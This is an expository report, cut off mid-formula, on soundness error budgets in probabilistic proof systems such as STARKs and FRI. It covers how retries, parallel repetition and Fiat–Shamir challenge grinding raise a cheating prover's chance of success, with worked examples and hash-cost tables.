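# Soundness error budgets when a prover can retry, grind or sample many times

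## What a soundness error is and how a verifier checks by sampling

A probabilistic proof system lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true without the verifier checking all of the evidence. The verifier checks a random sample instead, which leaves a small risk of accepting a false claim. The soundness error, written ε, is the highest probability, over all the cheating provers that the security model allows, that one attempt to prove a false claim succeeds. Blockchain operators use such systems to check large batches of transactions that other machines have processed. A similar problem arises when a test suite or an AI judge is used to decide whether a language model's code or proof is correct, but the error rate there is measured rather than proved.

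An error budget is the total chance of accepting something false that a system's designer will tolerate. If every prover had a single attempt, the designer would only need to account for the soundness error ε. But a prover may resubmit, search privately for a favorable challenge, or pick from a thousand candidates produced by an AI model, and each new attempt uses up some of the budget.

### Completeness and soundness

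A traditional mathematical proof is a fixed text that a reader can check line by line. Interactive proofs date from the 1980s. In these, the prover and the verifier exchange messages, and an invalid proof has a tiny but nonzero probability of passing, as Thaler explains in a 2022 survey. This probability has an explicit bound, and repetition shrinks it (Goldreich, *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, 2008).

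The claims at issue are usually about computations: this program, on this input, reaches output z after T steps. A verifier could settle the matter by running the program again, but that would cost as much as the original run. Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues, in *Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup*, set two conditions for a cheaper check. Completeness means that if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability 1. Soundness means that if the claim is false, then for any prover P* whatever,

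Pr[the verifier accepts after interacting with P*] ≤ ε.

The definition covers any P*, including one that ignores the protocol, has the verifier's full program and computes for as long as it likes. The only restriction is that P* cannot access the verifier's random choices in advance. So ε is a worst-case bound, and a low rate of false acceptances among the cheating strategies someone has tried does not establish it.

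Suppose a program runs for 2^30 steps, about a billion, and the prover writes out a table with one row per step. Assume for now that whenever the claim is false, at least half the rows contain an error that the verifier will notice on reading the row. The verifier picks q rows independently at random and accepts if it finds no errors. Each pick lands on an error-free row with probability at most 1/2, so the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^-q. A prover that puts errors in exactly half the rows achieves this bound, so the soundness error ε is 2^-q.

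With q = 20 the error is 2^-20, or about one in a million. LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as Negligible Success Probability* compares 2^-20 to the chance of a royal flush in five-card poker, and 2^-40, the error with forty rows, to the chance of royal flushes in two consecutive games. The error does not depend on the length of the table, so twenty rows give the same error for a billion steps as for a trillion.

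This error bound depends on the assumption about half the rows. In general, if a false claim spoils a fraction δ of the rows, the error after q picks is (1 − δ)^q, and an ordinary computation does not guarantee that δ is large. A prover can compute honestly up to some step, falsify that one step, and continue honestly from the wrong value. Only one row is then bad, and twenty picks find it about once in 54 million tries. Practical systems therefore have to force δ to be large. STARKs do so by encoding the table before anyone samples it, as the end of this section describes.

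### Committing to the table with a hash tree

Sampling works only if the prover fixes the table before learning which rows the verifier will check. A prover that knew the twenty positions first could fill in those rows correctly and leave the rest wrong. Sending the whole table in advance would prevent this, but at 32 bytes a row it takes up 34 gigabytes, and the verifier wants to avoid reading it all. The prover therefore sends a short commitment to the table instead.

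The lecture slides *Cryptographic Hash Functions* define a hash function as a function that maps a long input to a short output of fixed length, called the digest. The same input always yields the same digest, so the digest serves as a fingerprint of the input. Two different inputs with the same digest are called a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more inputs than digests, but nobody can find one in practice for a good hash function.

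To commit to the table, the prover hashes every row, then hashes the digests together in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single digest remains. This structure is called a hash tree or Merkle tree, and the last digest is its root. The verifier announces the random positions only after the prover has sent the root. For each position, the prover reveals the row and the neighbouring digest at every level of the tree, which makes thirty digests for 2^30 rows. The verifier recomputes the path and checks that it ends at the root. With 32-byte digests, opening twenty positions takes about 20 kilobytes.

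A prover cannot open the same position to two different rows without producing a hash collision. Marmsoler (2026) explains why in *Isabelle/STARK*, a formal model, with computer-checked proofs, of a STARK-style protocol. The two rows start different paths that end at the same root, so somewhere along the way different inputs must have produced the same digest. Marmsoler also notes that the argument covers only the positions that the verifier opens and does not reconstruct the rest of the table.

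Longer digests make collisions harder to find. For an ideal hash function with s-bit output, an attacker who computes t hashes finds a collision with probability at most t²/2^s, according to Starknet's *Explore the Full Security Analysis of STARK*, a guide from a blockchain network that runs on these proofs. The bound grows with the square of t because each new digest can collide with any earlier one, so designers make digests twice as long as the security level they want.

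In the interactive oracle proof, the model that Ben-Sasson and colleagues start from, the verifier can look up any entry of the prover's message directly, and soundness holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. When a hash tree replaces that direct access, soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited prover could find collisions wherever it needed them and then open each row with whichever value would pass the check. Cryptographers call such a system an argument and, when they are being strict, reserve the word "proof" for systems that are sound against unlimited provers. As Thaler describes it, "proofs" of false statements may exist for an argument, provided that finding them takes exorbitant computing power.

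The analysis usually also idealises the hash function as a random oracle. Mennink (2013) describes this as a function that returns a random output for each new input, and adds that no such construction exists in practice. The model is useful because an attacker can learn the hash of an input only by querying the oracle, so a proof can measure the attacker's effort by the number of queries. Real hash functions only approximate this behaviour, and applying a security proof in the random oracle model to a deployed system assumes that the approximation is good enough.

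### Bits of security

Engineers seldom quote ε by itself. They say that a system has 100 or 128 "bits of security", which refers to the work needed to break it and is not ε in another notation. Under the definition of *security strength* used by NIST, the US standards agency, a system has S bits if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient.

The measure also has to cover attacks that take little computation but are unlikely to succeed. If an attack takes W operations and succeeds with probability p, repeating it about 1/p times will probably produce a success, for a total of about W/p operations. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024), in *Bit Security*, treat the minimum of log2(W/p) over all possible attacks as the established definition of bit security for tasks such as forging a signature, where the attacker can tell when it has succeeded. An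 attack of 2^40 operations with a 2^-60 chance of success therefore limits the system to at most 100 bits, as does an attack of 2^100 operations that is sure to succeed.

The table example shows how far the two quantities can differ. Its sampling error of 2^-20 is a probability. If the verifier draws the twenty positions itself and allows one try, a prover that can't break the hash tree has about a one-in-a-million chance of cheating successfully, however much computing power it has. But the prover can sometimes make fresh attempts on its own machine, as can happen when a hash of its own messages supplies the challenge (the Fiat–Shamir transformation). If each attempt takes one hash computation, a successful cheat takes about 2^20 hashes on average. That is 20 bits of security, and a laptop can compute that many hashes in about a second.

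Designers therefore accept fewer bits of security where computing power does not help the attacker. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu report that 80 bits is usually considered more than acceptable for statistical security, which holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. They add that computational security typically calls for 128 bits or more, partly to leave room for better attacks.

Even in the cryptographic literature, "96 bits" has more than one meaning. Starknet defines the soundness error as a function e(t), the probability that an attacker who spends t units of computation gets a proof of a false statement accepted. Read strictly, 96 bits means that e(t) stays below 2^-96 for every t up to 2^96. The more common reading requires only that t/e(t) is at least 2^96 for every t. Under that reading, an attacker who computes 2^86 hashes could succeed with probability up to 2^-10, about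 one in a thousand, against a system that its operators correctly advertise as having 96 bits.

The looser reading makes it easy to add the errors from different ways of cheating. In Starknet's example, the underlying protocol contributes an error of t/2^96, and collisions in a 192-bit hash contribute t²/2^192. At t = 2^96 each term reaches 1, so the sum is 2 and t/e(t) falls to 2^95. The combined system therefore has 95 bits of security, one fewer than it would have with either source of error alone.

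A very small error probability may also hold only for attackers who do limited work. Marmsoler's main theorem concerns a claim about 1,023 successive squarings, which the verifier tests with 640 queries. It bounds the chance of accepting a wrong result by 2^-137, but only for provers that call the random oracle at most 2^20 times. That is about a million calls, which is very little computation for a real attacker. Marmsoler warns that the result is "not an unrestricted 137-bit work-factor guarantee". The theorem does not cover provers that make more calls, so the exponent cannot be read as bits of security.

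### STARKs and FRI

A STARK (scalable transparent argument of knowledge) is the hash-based proof system that Ben-Sasson and colleagues built on these ideas. It begins with a table like the one above. Each row holds the state of the computation at one step, and a few equations link it to the next row. In their teaching example, every number in a sequence is the product of the two before it. Each row holds two consecutive numbers, and the equations require the next row to hold the second number followed by the product of the two.

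The prover then encodes the table with redundancy. It treats each column of 2^30 entries as values of a polynomial of degree below 2^30 and evaluates that polynomial at, say, 2^33 new points. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which division works as usual. The rate ρ is the length of the original column divided by the length of the encoded one, here 1/8, and the blowup is its inverse, here 8. Two different polynomials of degree below 2^30 agree at fewer than 2^30 points, so changing even one entry of the original column changes more than 7/8 of the encoded one. This redundancy provides most of the convenient property that the table example assumed.

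To tie the encoding to the equations, the verifier sends random weights, and the prover uses them to combine all the equations into one polynomial. If the computation is correct, this polynomial is zero at every point that stands for a row, so it divides evenly by the simplest polynomial with zeros at those points. If even one step is false, the division is not even and the quotient is not a low-degree polynomial. The prover may substitute another low-degree polynomial for the quotient, but it will disagree with the encoded table at most positions. Checking the computation therefore reduces to checking whether certain committed data come from low-degree polynomials.

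FRI, the Fast Reed–Solomon Interactive Oracle Proof of Proximity, works by repeatedly folding a polynomial. In each fold, as the tutorial *Anatomy of a STARK, Part 3* describes it, the prover splits the polynomial into its even and odd powers, the verifier sends a random number α, and the prover multiplies the odd half by α and adds it to the even half. For example, if f(X) = 3 + 5X + 2X² + 7X³ and Y = X², the even half is 3 + 2Y and the odd half is 5 + 7Y. With α = 10, the folded polynomial is 53 + 72Y, which has half as many coefficients. Another fold with α = 2 leaves the constant 197. The prover commits to the data for each round in a hash tree before it learns the next α. A polynomial with 2^30 coefficients shrinks to a constant after thirty folds.

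The verifier then queries random positions. In the small example it might open f(1) = 17 and f(−1) = −7. At Y = 1, the even part is half their sum, 5, and the odd part is half their difference, 12. The folded polynomial should therefore equal 5 + 10 × 12 = 125 at Y = 1, and it does, since 53 + 72 = 125. The verifier follows each query through all the rounds in this way, because if it drew new positions in every round, a prover could move gradually from bad data to good through a mixture of the two.

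A prover whose starting data is far from any low-degree polynomial has two options. If it folds honestly, it almost always faces the same false claim at half the size. If it swaps in better data at some round, the new data must differ from the honest fold at many positions, and every query has a fair chance of hitting one of them. A prover that alters only a few positions escapes notice, but this does little harm because the remaining positions still determine the polynomial. According to Nethermind's *Fiat-Shamir security of FRI and related SNARKs* (2023), a passing test guarantees only that some low-degree polynomial agrees with the data outside a fraction δ of the positions, where the designer sets δ.

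Each query multiplies the error by a constant factor below 1, as each opened row did in the table example. A lower rate makes the factor smaller, but the prover must then encode and hash more data. The exact factor is partly conjectural, and the developers of Plonky3, a software library for building STARKs, caution against the old rule of counting log2(blowup) bits of security for each query.

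## How the error grows when a prover tries again

The soundness error ε limits what a cheating prover can achieve in one attempt. A prover whose false claim fails can often submit again, and it needs only one acceptance. Suppose it makes N attempts and the verifier draws fresh random numbers for each. Every attempt then fails with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever happened in the earlier ones, so all N fail with probability at least (1 − ε)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore at most

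1 − (1 − ε)^N.

A prover that achieves the full ε every time reaches this value exactly.

The simpler bound Nε comes from the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. The two formulas nearly agree while Nε is small. For ε = 2^-20, the error of the twenty-row check, both give about 0.1% after 1,000 attempts. After 100,000 attempts, the prover's chance of having succeeded is 9.1% and the bound is 9.5%. After a million, the figures are 61% and 95%. They separate because the sum counts a run of attempts twice if two of them succeed. The prover reaches a 50% chance of success after about 727,000 attempts, and past 2^20 attempts the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

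The union bound holds even when the attempts are not independent. If a lock opens to a random 20-bit code, someone who never repeats a guess opens it within N guesses with probability exactly N/2^20, because each failure rules out one code. After a million guesses the chance is 95%, compared with 61% if the guesses were independent. Designers usually work with Nε for this reason, and at the tiny probabilities they aim for, it is almost equal to the probability for independent attempts.

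NIST's *Block Cipher Modes* applies the same arithmetic to message authentication codes, which are short tags that a sender computes from a message and a secret key, and that the receiver recomputes to check the message. A forger without the key who picks a T-bit tag at random gets it right with probability 2^-T. The designer chooses how many invalid messages the system will reject before it retires the key, and the highest acceptable risk of accepting a forgery. The standard then requires T ≥ log2(rejections/risk). With 1,024 rejections and a risk of 2^-20, the tag needs 30 bits, 20 for the risk and 10 for the attempts. NIST considers 64 bits sufficient for most applications and allows shorter tags only where the system limits failed attempts. NIST (2024) has since asked for public comment on whether to make a minimum such as 64 bits compulsory.

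### Repeating the check

A verifier can respond by running its check k times within each attempt and accepting only if every run passes. If the runs are independent, the error falls from ε to ε^k. *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* (Haitner, 2009) illustrates this with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. A program can guess the answer to the simplest kind with probability 1/36. Its chance of guessing five in a row is about one in 60 million, although a long series would take users too much time.

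Retries add to the prover's chance while repetitions multiply it down, and this favours the verifier. To keep the total risk over N attempts below a target δ, the verifier needs Nε^k ≤ δ, which gives

k ≥ (log2(1/δ) + log2 N) / log2(1/ε).

With ε = 1/2 and δ = 2^-40, the protocol needs 40 repetitions if the prover gets one attempt. It needs 60 if the prover gets a million attempts, because log2 of a million is just under 20, and 70 if the prover gets a billion. Between a million and a billion attempts, a cheating prover's effort rises a thousandfold, while the work of checking each submission rises by a sixth. The honest prover's work also rises by a sixth, since it has to answer every repetition.

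If honest provers sometimes fail, requiring every run to pass can reject many of them. An honest prover that passes each run with probability 95% passes all of twenty runs only 36% of the time. Accepting 18 or more passes out of twenty raises this to 92%, but it also makes cheating easier. With ε = 1/2, a cheating prover succeeds with probability 211/2^20, or about one in 5,000, compared with one in a million when every run must pass. The verifier can bring the error back down by adding runs and raising the threshold in proportion.

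Repetition also can't reduce the error below the chance of breaking something that all the runs share. In *Sequential Iteration of Interactive Arguments and an Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument for NP*, Damgård (1997) studied protocols that repeat a step many times using one instance of a hard computational problem, and concluded that the error can't be expected to fall truly exponentially. A prover that solves that instance can cheat in every run. For example, if a prover has a 2^-50 chance of finding a useful collision in the hash function that every run uses, the error is still at least 2^-50 after a hundred runs.

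### Why running the copies in parallel can fail

Running k copies one after another multiplies the number of messages by k. On a slow network, exchanging them can take longer than the computation, so a verifier may prefer to run all the copies at once. For interactive proofs, the error still falls exponentially with k. For arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power, Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor found in *Does parallel repetition lower the error in computationally sound protocols?* that the error may not fall at all.

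Haitner explains their counterexample with safes, which stand for commitments. The verifier locks a random bit b in a safe and hands the safe to the prover. The prover hands back a different safe containing a bit b′. The verifier then gives the prover the key to the first safe, and the prover opens the second. The verifier accepts if the two bits match. A prover that cannot look inside the first safe can only guess b, so the soundness error is 1/2.

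Running two copies in parallel leaves the error at 1/2 instead of reducing it to 1/4. A cheating prover receives two locked safes, one from each verifier, containing bits b1 and b2. It replies to each verifier with the other verifier's safe. When both verifiers hand over their keys, the prover can open everything it sent. Each verifier then compares b1 with b2, so both accept whenever the bits are equal, which is half the time. The trick fails when the runs take place one after the other, because the second safe does not exist until the first run is over.

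Bellare and colleagues needed a different protocol for each number of copies k. *Parallel repetition of computationally sound protocols revisited* (Pietrzak and Wikström, 2012) gives a single eight-round argument whose error stays above a constant for any polynomial number of copies.

Parallel repetition can fail only if the verifier's messages carry hidden information. *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* (Huang and Kalai, 2025) reviews the cases where it works. One is public-coin protocols, such as STARKs, in which the verifier sends only random coins. Messages from other copies don't help the prover, because it could have tossed those coins itself. Parallel repetition also works for arguments with at most three messages, even if the verifier keeps secrets.

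The guaranteed rate can be slower than ε^k, though. Huang and Kalai extended the public-coin result to provers with quantum computers. For a protocol with m messages, their bound on the error shrinks exponentially in k/m², up to a constant factor, whereas sequential repetition gives an exponent of k. The base is also weaker. For a protocol with error 1/2, it is about 0.84, so each repetition contributes only a quarter of a bit before the division by m². This is a limit of the proof technique, and nobody has shown an attack that does as well as the bound allows, but a designer who wants a proven error has to use the proven rate.

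Modifying the protocol can make parallel repetition reduce the error again. In Haitner's version, which has m rounds, the verifier has a 1/(4m) chance in each round of stopping and accepting. It therefore accepts early in at most a quarter of runs, and parallel repetition then reduces the error to any level. This works because the prover can no longer rely on one verifier to open a commitment that the prover has passed to another.

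*Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments* (Brakerski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The verifier encrypts its messages, and the honest prover computes its replies on the ciphertexts. The error of k parallel copies is then at most ε^k plus a negligible term, even against quantum provers. Under a threshold rule, the bound is the same as for k independent runs, so the one-in-5,000 figure above would also hold in parallel. The drawback is that the honest prover must do all its work under encryption.

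### Resubmitting, fresh randomness and fixed secrets

A deterministic checker, which uses no randomness, returns the same result every time it checks the same proof. Resubmitting a rejected proof to such a checker therefore gives the prover no new chance, and only a different proof counts as another attempt.

If the verifier draws new random positions for each submission, the prover can resubmit the same bad table unchanged and get a new chance of passing each time. Keeping a list of rejected hash roots does not help the verifier much, since the prover can change one unimportant byte to get a new root.

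A verifier might also draw its random positions once, keep them secret and use them for every submission. This has a much worse flaw than the sampling check, because a prover can learn the positions from the verifier's answers. Suppose a verifier secretly reads the same five rows of every 100-row table and answers only "accept" or "reject". A false claim spoils at least half the rows, so a prover that knows nothing about the positions has less than a 3% chance of getting one accepted. But the prover can start with an honest table for a true claim, spoil row 1 and submit it. It then repairs row 1, spoils row 2 and submits again, continuing through the table. The verifier rejects exactly the tables whose spoiled row is one of its five. Within 100 attempts the prover knows all five positions and can get any false claim accepted by filling in those rows correctly. A prover that spoils rows in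 groups and halves the group at each step needs at most 35 submissions to find the positions.

Reading more rows does not solve the problem. With 40 fixed rows out of 1,000, a prover that has learned nothing passes with probability below 2^-40. If the verifier drew fresh rows for each attempt, 1,000 attempts would give the prover less than a one-in-a-billion chance. With fixed rows, 1,000 attempts reveal all 40 positions, and the next false claim is certain to pass. The union bound still holds, but it adds up the true chance of each attempt, which is 1, not ε, once the prover knows the positions.

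The 20-bit lock also has a fixed secret, but each rejection rules out only one of about a million codes. The prover can find the five rows much faster because it can test each row separately. If it had to guess the whole set at once, it would need tens of millions of attempts, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five rows out of 100. The security of a fixed secret check therefore depends on how much each rejection reveals, as well as on how many possible secrets there are. The same is true of a hidden test suite that grades one AI-written program after another.

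Cryptographers define soundness against a single attempt separately from soundness against repeated attempts. *Reusable Designated-Verifier NIZKs for all NP from CDH* (Quach, Rothblum and Wichs, 2022) studies proofs that only the holder of a secret key can check. One-time soundness covers a single proof of a single statement, while reusable soundness must hold even if the prover submits many proofs and sees whether the verifier accepts each one. Reusable soundness is much harder to get. Public-key encryption alone is enough for one-time schemes for general statements, but before this paper, every known reusable scheme for general statements relied on assumptions strong enough to give proofs that anyone can check.

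The simplest remedy is to draw new positions for every submission. A verifier that cannot store or generate fresh randomness can instead compute the positions from a secret key and the submission, using a keyed function whose outputs look random. The input should include the commitment to the table as well as the claim, because otherwise the prover could keep the claim fixed and learn the positions by submitting one damaged table after another. In the hash-tree protocol, the verifier must tell the prover which positions to open, so the prover would know any reused positions after a single run.

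### What counts as an attempt

If one false acceptance anywhere does the damage, the error budget must cover all attempts together, including those at different claims, from different accounts and by different provers. Suppose a service checks proofs with ε = 2^-20 and allows each account 1,000 attempts. A prover with one account has about a 0.1% chance of cheating successfully. A prover with a thousand accounts gets a million attempts and a 61% chance. The limit per account therefore protects the service only if accounts are hard to obtain.

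The same holds over time. A service that checks one proof every ten minutes for ten years checks about 526,000 proofs, or roughly 2^19. If all of them could be false and each check has an error of 2^-40, the risk over the decade is at most about 2^-21. If the checks have different errors, the designer adds them up. One attempt against an old verifier with ε = 2^-20 uses as much of the error budget as about a million attempts against a newer one with ε = 2^-40.

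*Forgery limits on packet protection*, a proposal from the discussions among QUIC's designers, compares QUIC, a protocol that carries encrypted web traffic, with the older protocol TLS. TLS ends the connection at the first forged message, so an attacker gets one guess per connection. QUIC ignores forged packets, so an attacker can keep guessing. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2025) gives the bounds that turn a target risk into a limit on guesses. For the cipher ChaCha20-Poly1305, v forgery attempts succeed with probability at most v(L + 1)/2^103, where L is the message length in 16-byte blocks. With messages of about 2^10 blocks and a target of 2^-57, the limit is 2^36 attempts. For AES-GCM, another common cipher, the same target allows 2^60 attempts.

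An attacker succeeds by forging one packet under any key, so an endpoint that restarts its count of failed packets with each new key could stay below the limit while the attacker's overall chance of success keeps growing. *New confidentiality and integrity limits* therefore proposed that the counters must not reset when the key changes. The QUIC text that ekr (2020) approved in *Expand AEAD limits to consider multi-user security* requires each endpoint to count failed packets "across all keys" and close the connection when the total exceeds the limit. NIST likewise counts failures across all implementations that share a key.

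Counting rejections works because of completeness. If the verifier always accepts honest proofs, a rejection means that someone cheated or the data was damaged in transit. Günther and colleagues define v as the number of failures plus one, because the last attempt may succeed. They also allow the acceptable risk to differ when an attacker has many keys to choose from and does not care which one breaks. A messaging company might tolerate a higher chance that at least one of its users receives a forged message than that a particular user does. A blockchain that would lose all its deposits to one false proof cannot accept that higher risk.

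### When the number of attempts is unknown

The formula for k needs N, which may be unknown for a verifier that will run for years. The union bound still helps, because it allows any division of the budget, even into infinitely many unequal parts, as long as the parts add up to no more than the total. Günther and colleagues, for example, suggest dividing an overall risk of 2^-60 into 2^-61 for forgery and 2^-61 for loss of confidentiality.

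The usual choice gives attempt i the share

δ_i = 6δ / (π² i²)

of the total failure probability δ. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … over all whole numbers equals π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly δ. The first attempt gets 61% of the budget, the second 15% and the hundredth 0.006%. A share proportional to 1/i would not work, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) uses shares proportional to 1/i² in this way to show that an algorithm's error estimates hold at every step of an unlimited run.

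With a basic check of error 1/2, attempt i needs log2(1/δ) + 2 log2 i + 0.72 repetitions, rounded up. For δ = 2^-40, this gives 41 repetitions for the first attempt and 81 for the millionth. A designer who knew from the start that there would be a million attempts could use 60 for each, 21 fewer than the millionth attempt needs without that knowledge.

Grouping the attempts reduces the number of extra repetitions. The first group contains one attempt, the next two, the next four, and so on. Each group receives a share of δ under the 1/i² rule, and that share is divided equally among its attempts. The millionth attempt is in the twentieth group, so the rule divides by 20² instead of a million squared. Dividing by the group's size, about half a million, adds 19 repetitions, for a total of 69.

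| Attempt number i | Repetitions if the designer knew there would be i attempts | Share proportional to 1/i² | Doubling groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 61 | 57 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 81 | 69 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 70 | 101 | 80 |

The designer can also choose a schedule that falls more slowly at first. *Time-uniform concentration bounds for iterative algorithms* (2025) gives stage i of an algorithm the share δ/(i + 10)², so neighbouring early stages get almost the same amount. The shares sum to only about a tenth of δ.

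Under any schedule, the verifier needs the number i of the current attempt, so all accounts and all copies of the verifier must share one counter. The verifier can't count attempts that a prover makes offline, so a budget for those has to assume a limit on the prover's computing power instead.

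## Trying challenges offline with the Fiat–Shamir transformation

A verifier that sends its challenges over a network can count a prover's attempts. With the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover computes each challenge itself by hashing everything the verifier would have seen so far, so it can make attempts that the verifier cannot count. Fiat and Shamir introduced the method in 1986 to turn identification schemes into digital signatures. According to *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025), nearly all systems that use short, quickly checked proofs now depend on it.

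Designers accept the risk because the resulting proof is a single file that anyone can check at any time. For example, *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains that voters can prove their ballots are well formed without exchanging messages with a verifier in real time.

### A three-message protocol and its hashed form

Suppose a prover claims that a number x has a square root modulo n, meaning that w² − x is a multiple of n for some w. Let n = 77 and x = 23. The prover knows the square root w = 10, which works because 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. The protocol has three messages.

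1. Commitment: the prover picks a random r and sends a = r². With r = 5, a is 25.
2. Challenge: the verifier tosses a coin and sends the result, 0 or 1.
3. Answer: the prover sends z = r if the challenge is 0 and z = r × w if it is 1. The verifier checks that z² equals a in the first case and a × x in the second.

If the challenge is 1, the prover answers 50, and both 50² and 25 × 23 leave a remainder of 36 when divided by n. The verifier also rejects numbers that share a factor with n. In practice n has hundreds of digits, and someone who does not know its factors cannot efficiently tell which numbers have square roots modulo n.

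Now suppose the claim is false. The number 6 has no square root modulo 77. If a and 6a both had square roots, 6 would have one too, so the prover can answer at most one of the two challenges for any commitment a. It has to guess which challenge will come. If it expects a 1, it can choose the answer z = 10 first and then compute the commitment a = 68, because 68 × 6 and 10² both leave 23. If the challenge turns out to be 0, the prover cannot answer, because 68 has no square root. The soundness error ε is therefore 1/2, and running forty copies in parallel gives a 40-bit challenge and an error of 2^-40.

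The row check from the start of this report has the same structure, with the hash root as the commitment, the random positions as the challenge and the opened rows as the answer. But a half-spoiled table can survive many different challenges, though these are only a 2^-20 share of the total. Attema (2026) notes that many modern proofs, especially those with hash-tree commitments, lack special soundness for reasonable parameters. Special soundness means that answers to a few different challenges on one commitment are enough to establish the claim. The attacks below depend on ε, the largest share of challenges that a false claim can survive.

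In the non-interactive form, the prover computes its forty commitments, hashes them together with the claim, and uses the first forty bits of the digest as the challenge. It then publishes the commitments and answers. The verifier recomputes the hash and checks the answers as before. The prover must choose its commitments before it can compute the challenge, and any change to them produces a new, unpredictable challenge.

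### Grinding for a favourable challenge

A cheating prover guesses the forty challenge bits, builds forty commitments that fit the guess, and hashes them. If the digest matches the guess, it has a valid proof of a false claim. Otherwise it changes one commitment and hashes again, a process called challenge grinding. *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (Don, Fehr and Majenz, 2020) describes the general form of this attack, in which the prover picks a challenge c and an answer z, computes the commitment a that fits them, and tries new pairs until the hash of the claim and a equals c.

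With a hash tree, the prover commits to a bad table and checks whether the derived positions miss all the bad rows. In *Tight Security Bounds for Micali’s SNARGs*, Chiesa and Yogev give two ways to get another challenge. The prover can change one entry of the table, which changes the root. If the protocol includes a salt, a random value that the prover adds to the hashed data, the prover can change that instead.

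Changing one of 2^30 rows means recomputing 31 hashes, but the prover doesn't have to do this for every attempt. It can prepare a million versions of the left half of the tree and a million of the right half, using about 60 million hashes in all. Pairing them gives a trillion different roots, and trying each one takes one hash for the root and one for the challenge.

The prover discards its failed attempts and sends only the proof that passes, so the verifier cannot count the failures. Per-account limits, lists of rejected roots and rules for closing a connection therefore have no effect on these attempts. The successful proof also passes the same checks as an honest one.

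### Why Q hashes give a success probability of about Qε

Suppose the prover computes at most Q hashes. In the random oracle model, each new combination of claim and commitments gets a fresh random challenge, which the prover can answer with probability at most ε. Hashing the same combination again returns the same challenge, so it doesn't help. By the union bound, the prover can answer at least one of the Q challenges with probability at most Qε. The prover could also publish a proof without computing its challenge, but the verifier's hash would then produce a fresh random challenge, which adds at most ε. The total soundness error is therefore at most (Q + 1)ε.

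This bound also covers a prover that changes its claim between attempts, because the claim is part of the hashed data. The bound is nearly tight, because a grinding prover that succeeds with probability ε on each attempt has an overall success probability close to Qε, just like a prover that resubmits online.

The loss depends on how many challenge values help a cheating prover, as well as on the length of the hash output. *VRMaaS* (2026) proposes a service that proves it has correctly run a reward model, a model that scores a language model's answers during training. It bounds the loss from Q hash queries by Q/2^κ, where κ is the output length in bits. That bound suits protocols in which very few challenge values help a cheating prover. In the twenty-row check, a 256-bit digest selects only twenty rows, and one digest in 2^20 selects rows that are all clean. Grinding therefore takes about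 a million attempts, however long the digest is.

The designer can use the previous section's formula for repeated checks, with Q in place of the number of attempts N. To hold the risk at 2^-40 against 2^80 offline hashes, the row check needs 120 rows, compared with 60 for a million online attempts. The opened rows and digests grow from about 60 to about 119 kilobytes.

### A 40-bit challenge at today's hash rates

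Forty bits of soundness are enough in a live exchange. If the verifier draws a fresh challenge each time and stops after 1,000 failures, a false claim gets through with probability below one in a billion. A prover working offline needs about 2^40 (1.1 trillion) hashes on average to get a false claim through. A high-end graphics card computes on the order of ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it would need about two minutes.

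Bitcoin mining shows how fast purpose-built machines can hash. Miners also search by trial and error, varying a block of data until its hash falls below a target. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) puts the network's hash rate at 1,038.6 exahashes per second from 27 November 2026, or about 10^21 hashes a second. The rate was similar earlier in the year. Cook (2026), in *bitcoin mining difficulty*, gave about 10^21 in February, and EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) reported a 30-day average of almost 1.1 × 10^21 in late October. At that rate, 2^40 hashes take about a nanosecond.

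Mining income also gives a rough price for hashing. BTC Mining Markets calculates that a miner computing 10^15 hashes a second earns 0.00043328 bitcoin a day, before fees. At the late-November price of $59,864 per bitcoin, that is about $26, so a dollar pays for roughly 3.3 × 10^18 hashes.

| Error per attempt | Time for 10 billion hashes a second | Time at Bitcoin's hash rate | Cost at mining prices |
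|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-40 | 2 minutes | 1 nanosecond | Under a millionth of a dollar |
| 2^-64 | 58 years | 18 milliseconds | $5.50 |
| 2^-80 | 4 million years | 19 minutes | $360,000 |
| 2^-100 | 4 trillion years | 39 years | $380 billion |
| 2^-128 | 10^21 years | 10 billion years | $10^20 |

The last two columns assume hardware that an attacker can't rent. Bitcoin mining chips compute only Bitcoin's own hash, which applies SHA-256 twice to a block header, so an attacker would have to design and manufacture chips for the proof system's hash. The figures indicate what hashing costs once an industry has built specialized chips at scale, which makes them a cautious guide for a system that protects large deposits for many years.

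A verifier that can send one message can limit the prover's search time. It sends a fresh random number, requires the prover to include it in the hash, and accepts only proofs that arrive within ten seconds. The prover can't start grinding early, so the graphics card has time for about 10^11 attempts, which give a 9% chance of success against a 40-bit challenge. That chance is still far higher than with a live challenge, and the proof is no longer a single file that anyone can check later.

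### Adding the cost of hash collisions

Row checks and STARKs need a second error term, because a prover that breaks the hash tree can change its data after seeing the challenge. The standard example is Micali's 1994 construction. It starts from a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a long string that a verifier can check by reading a few random positions. The prover commits to the string with a hash tree, as in the row check, but derives the positions from the root. The result is a succinct non-interactive argument (SNARG).

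The older analysis bounds the chance that a prover with Q hash queries gets a false claim accepted by

Q·ε + 4Q²/2^λ,

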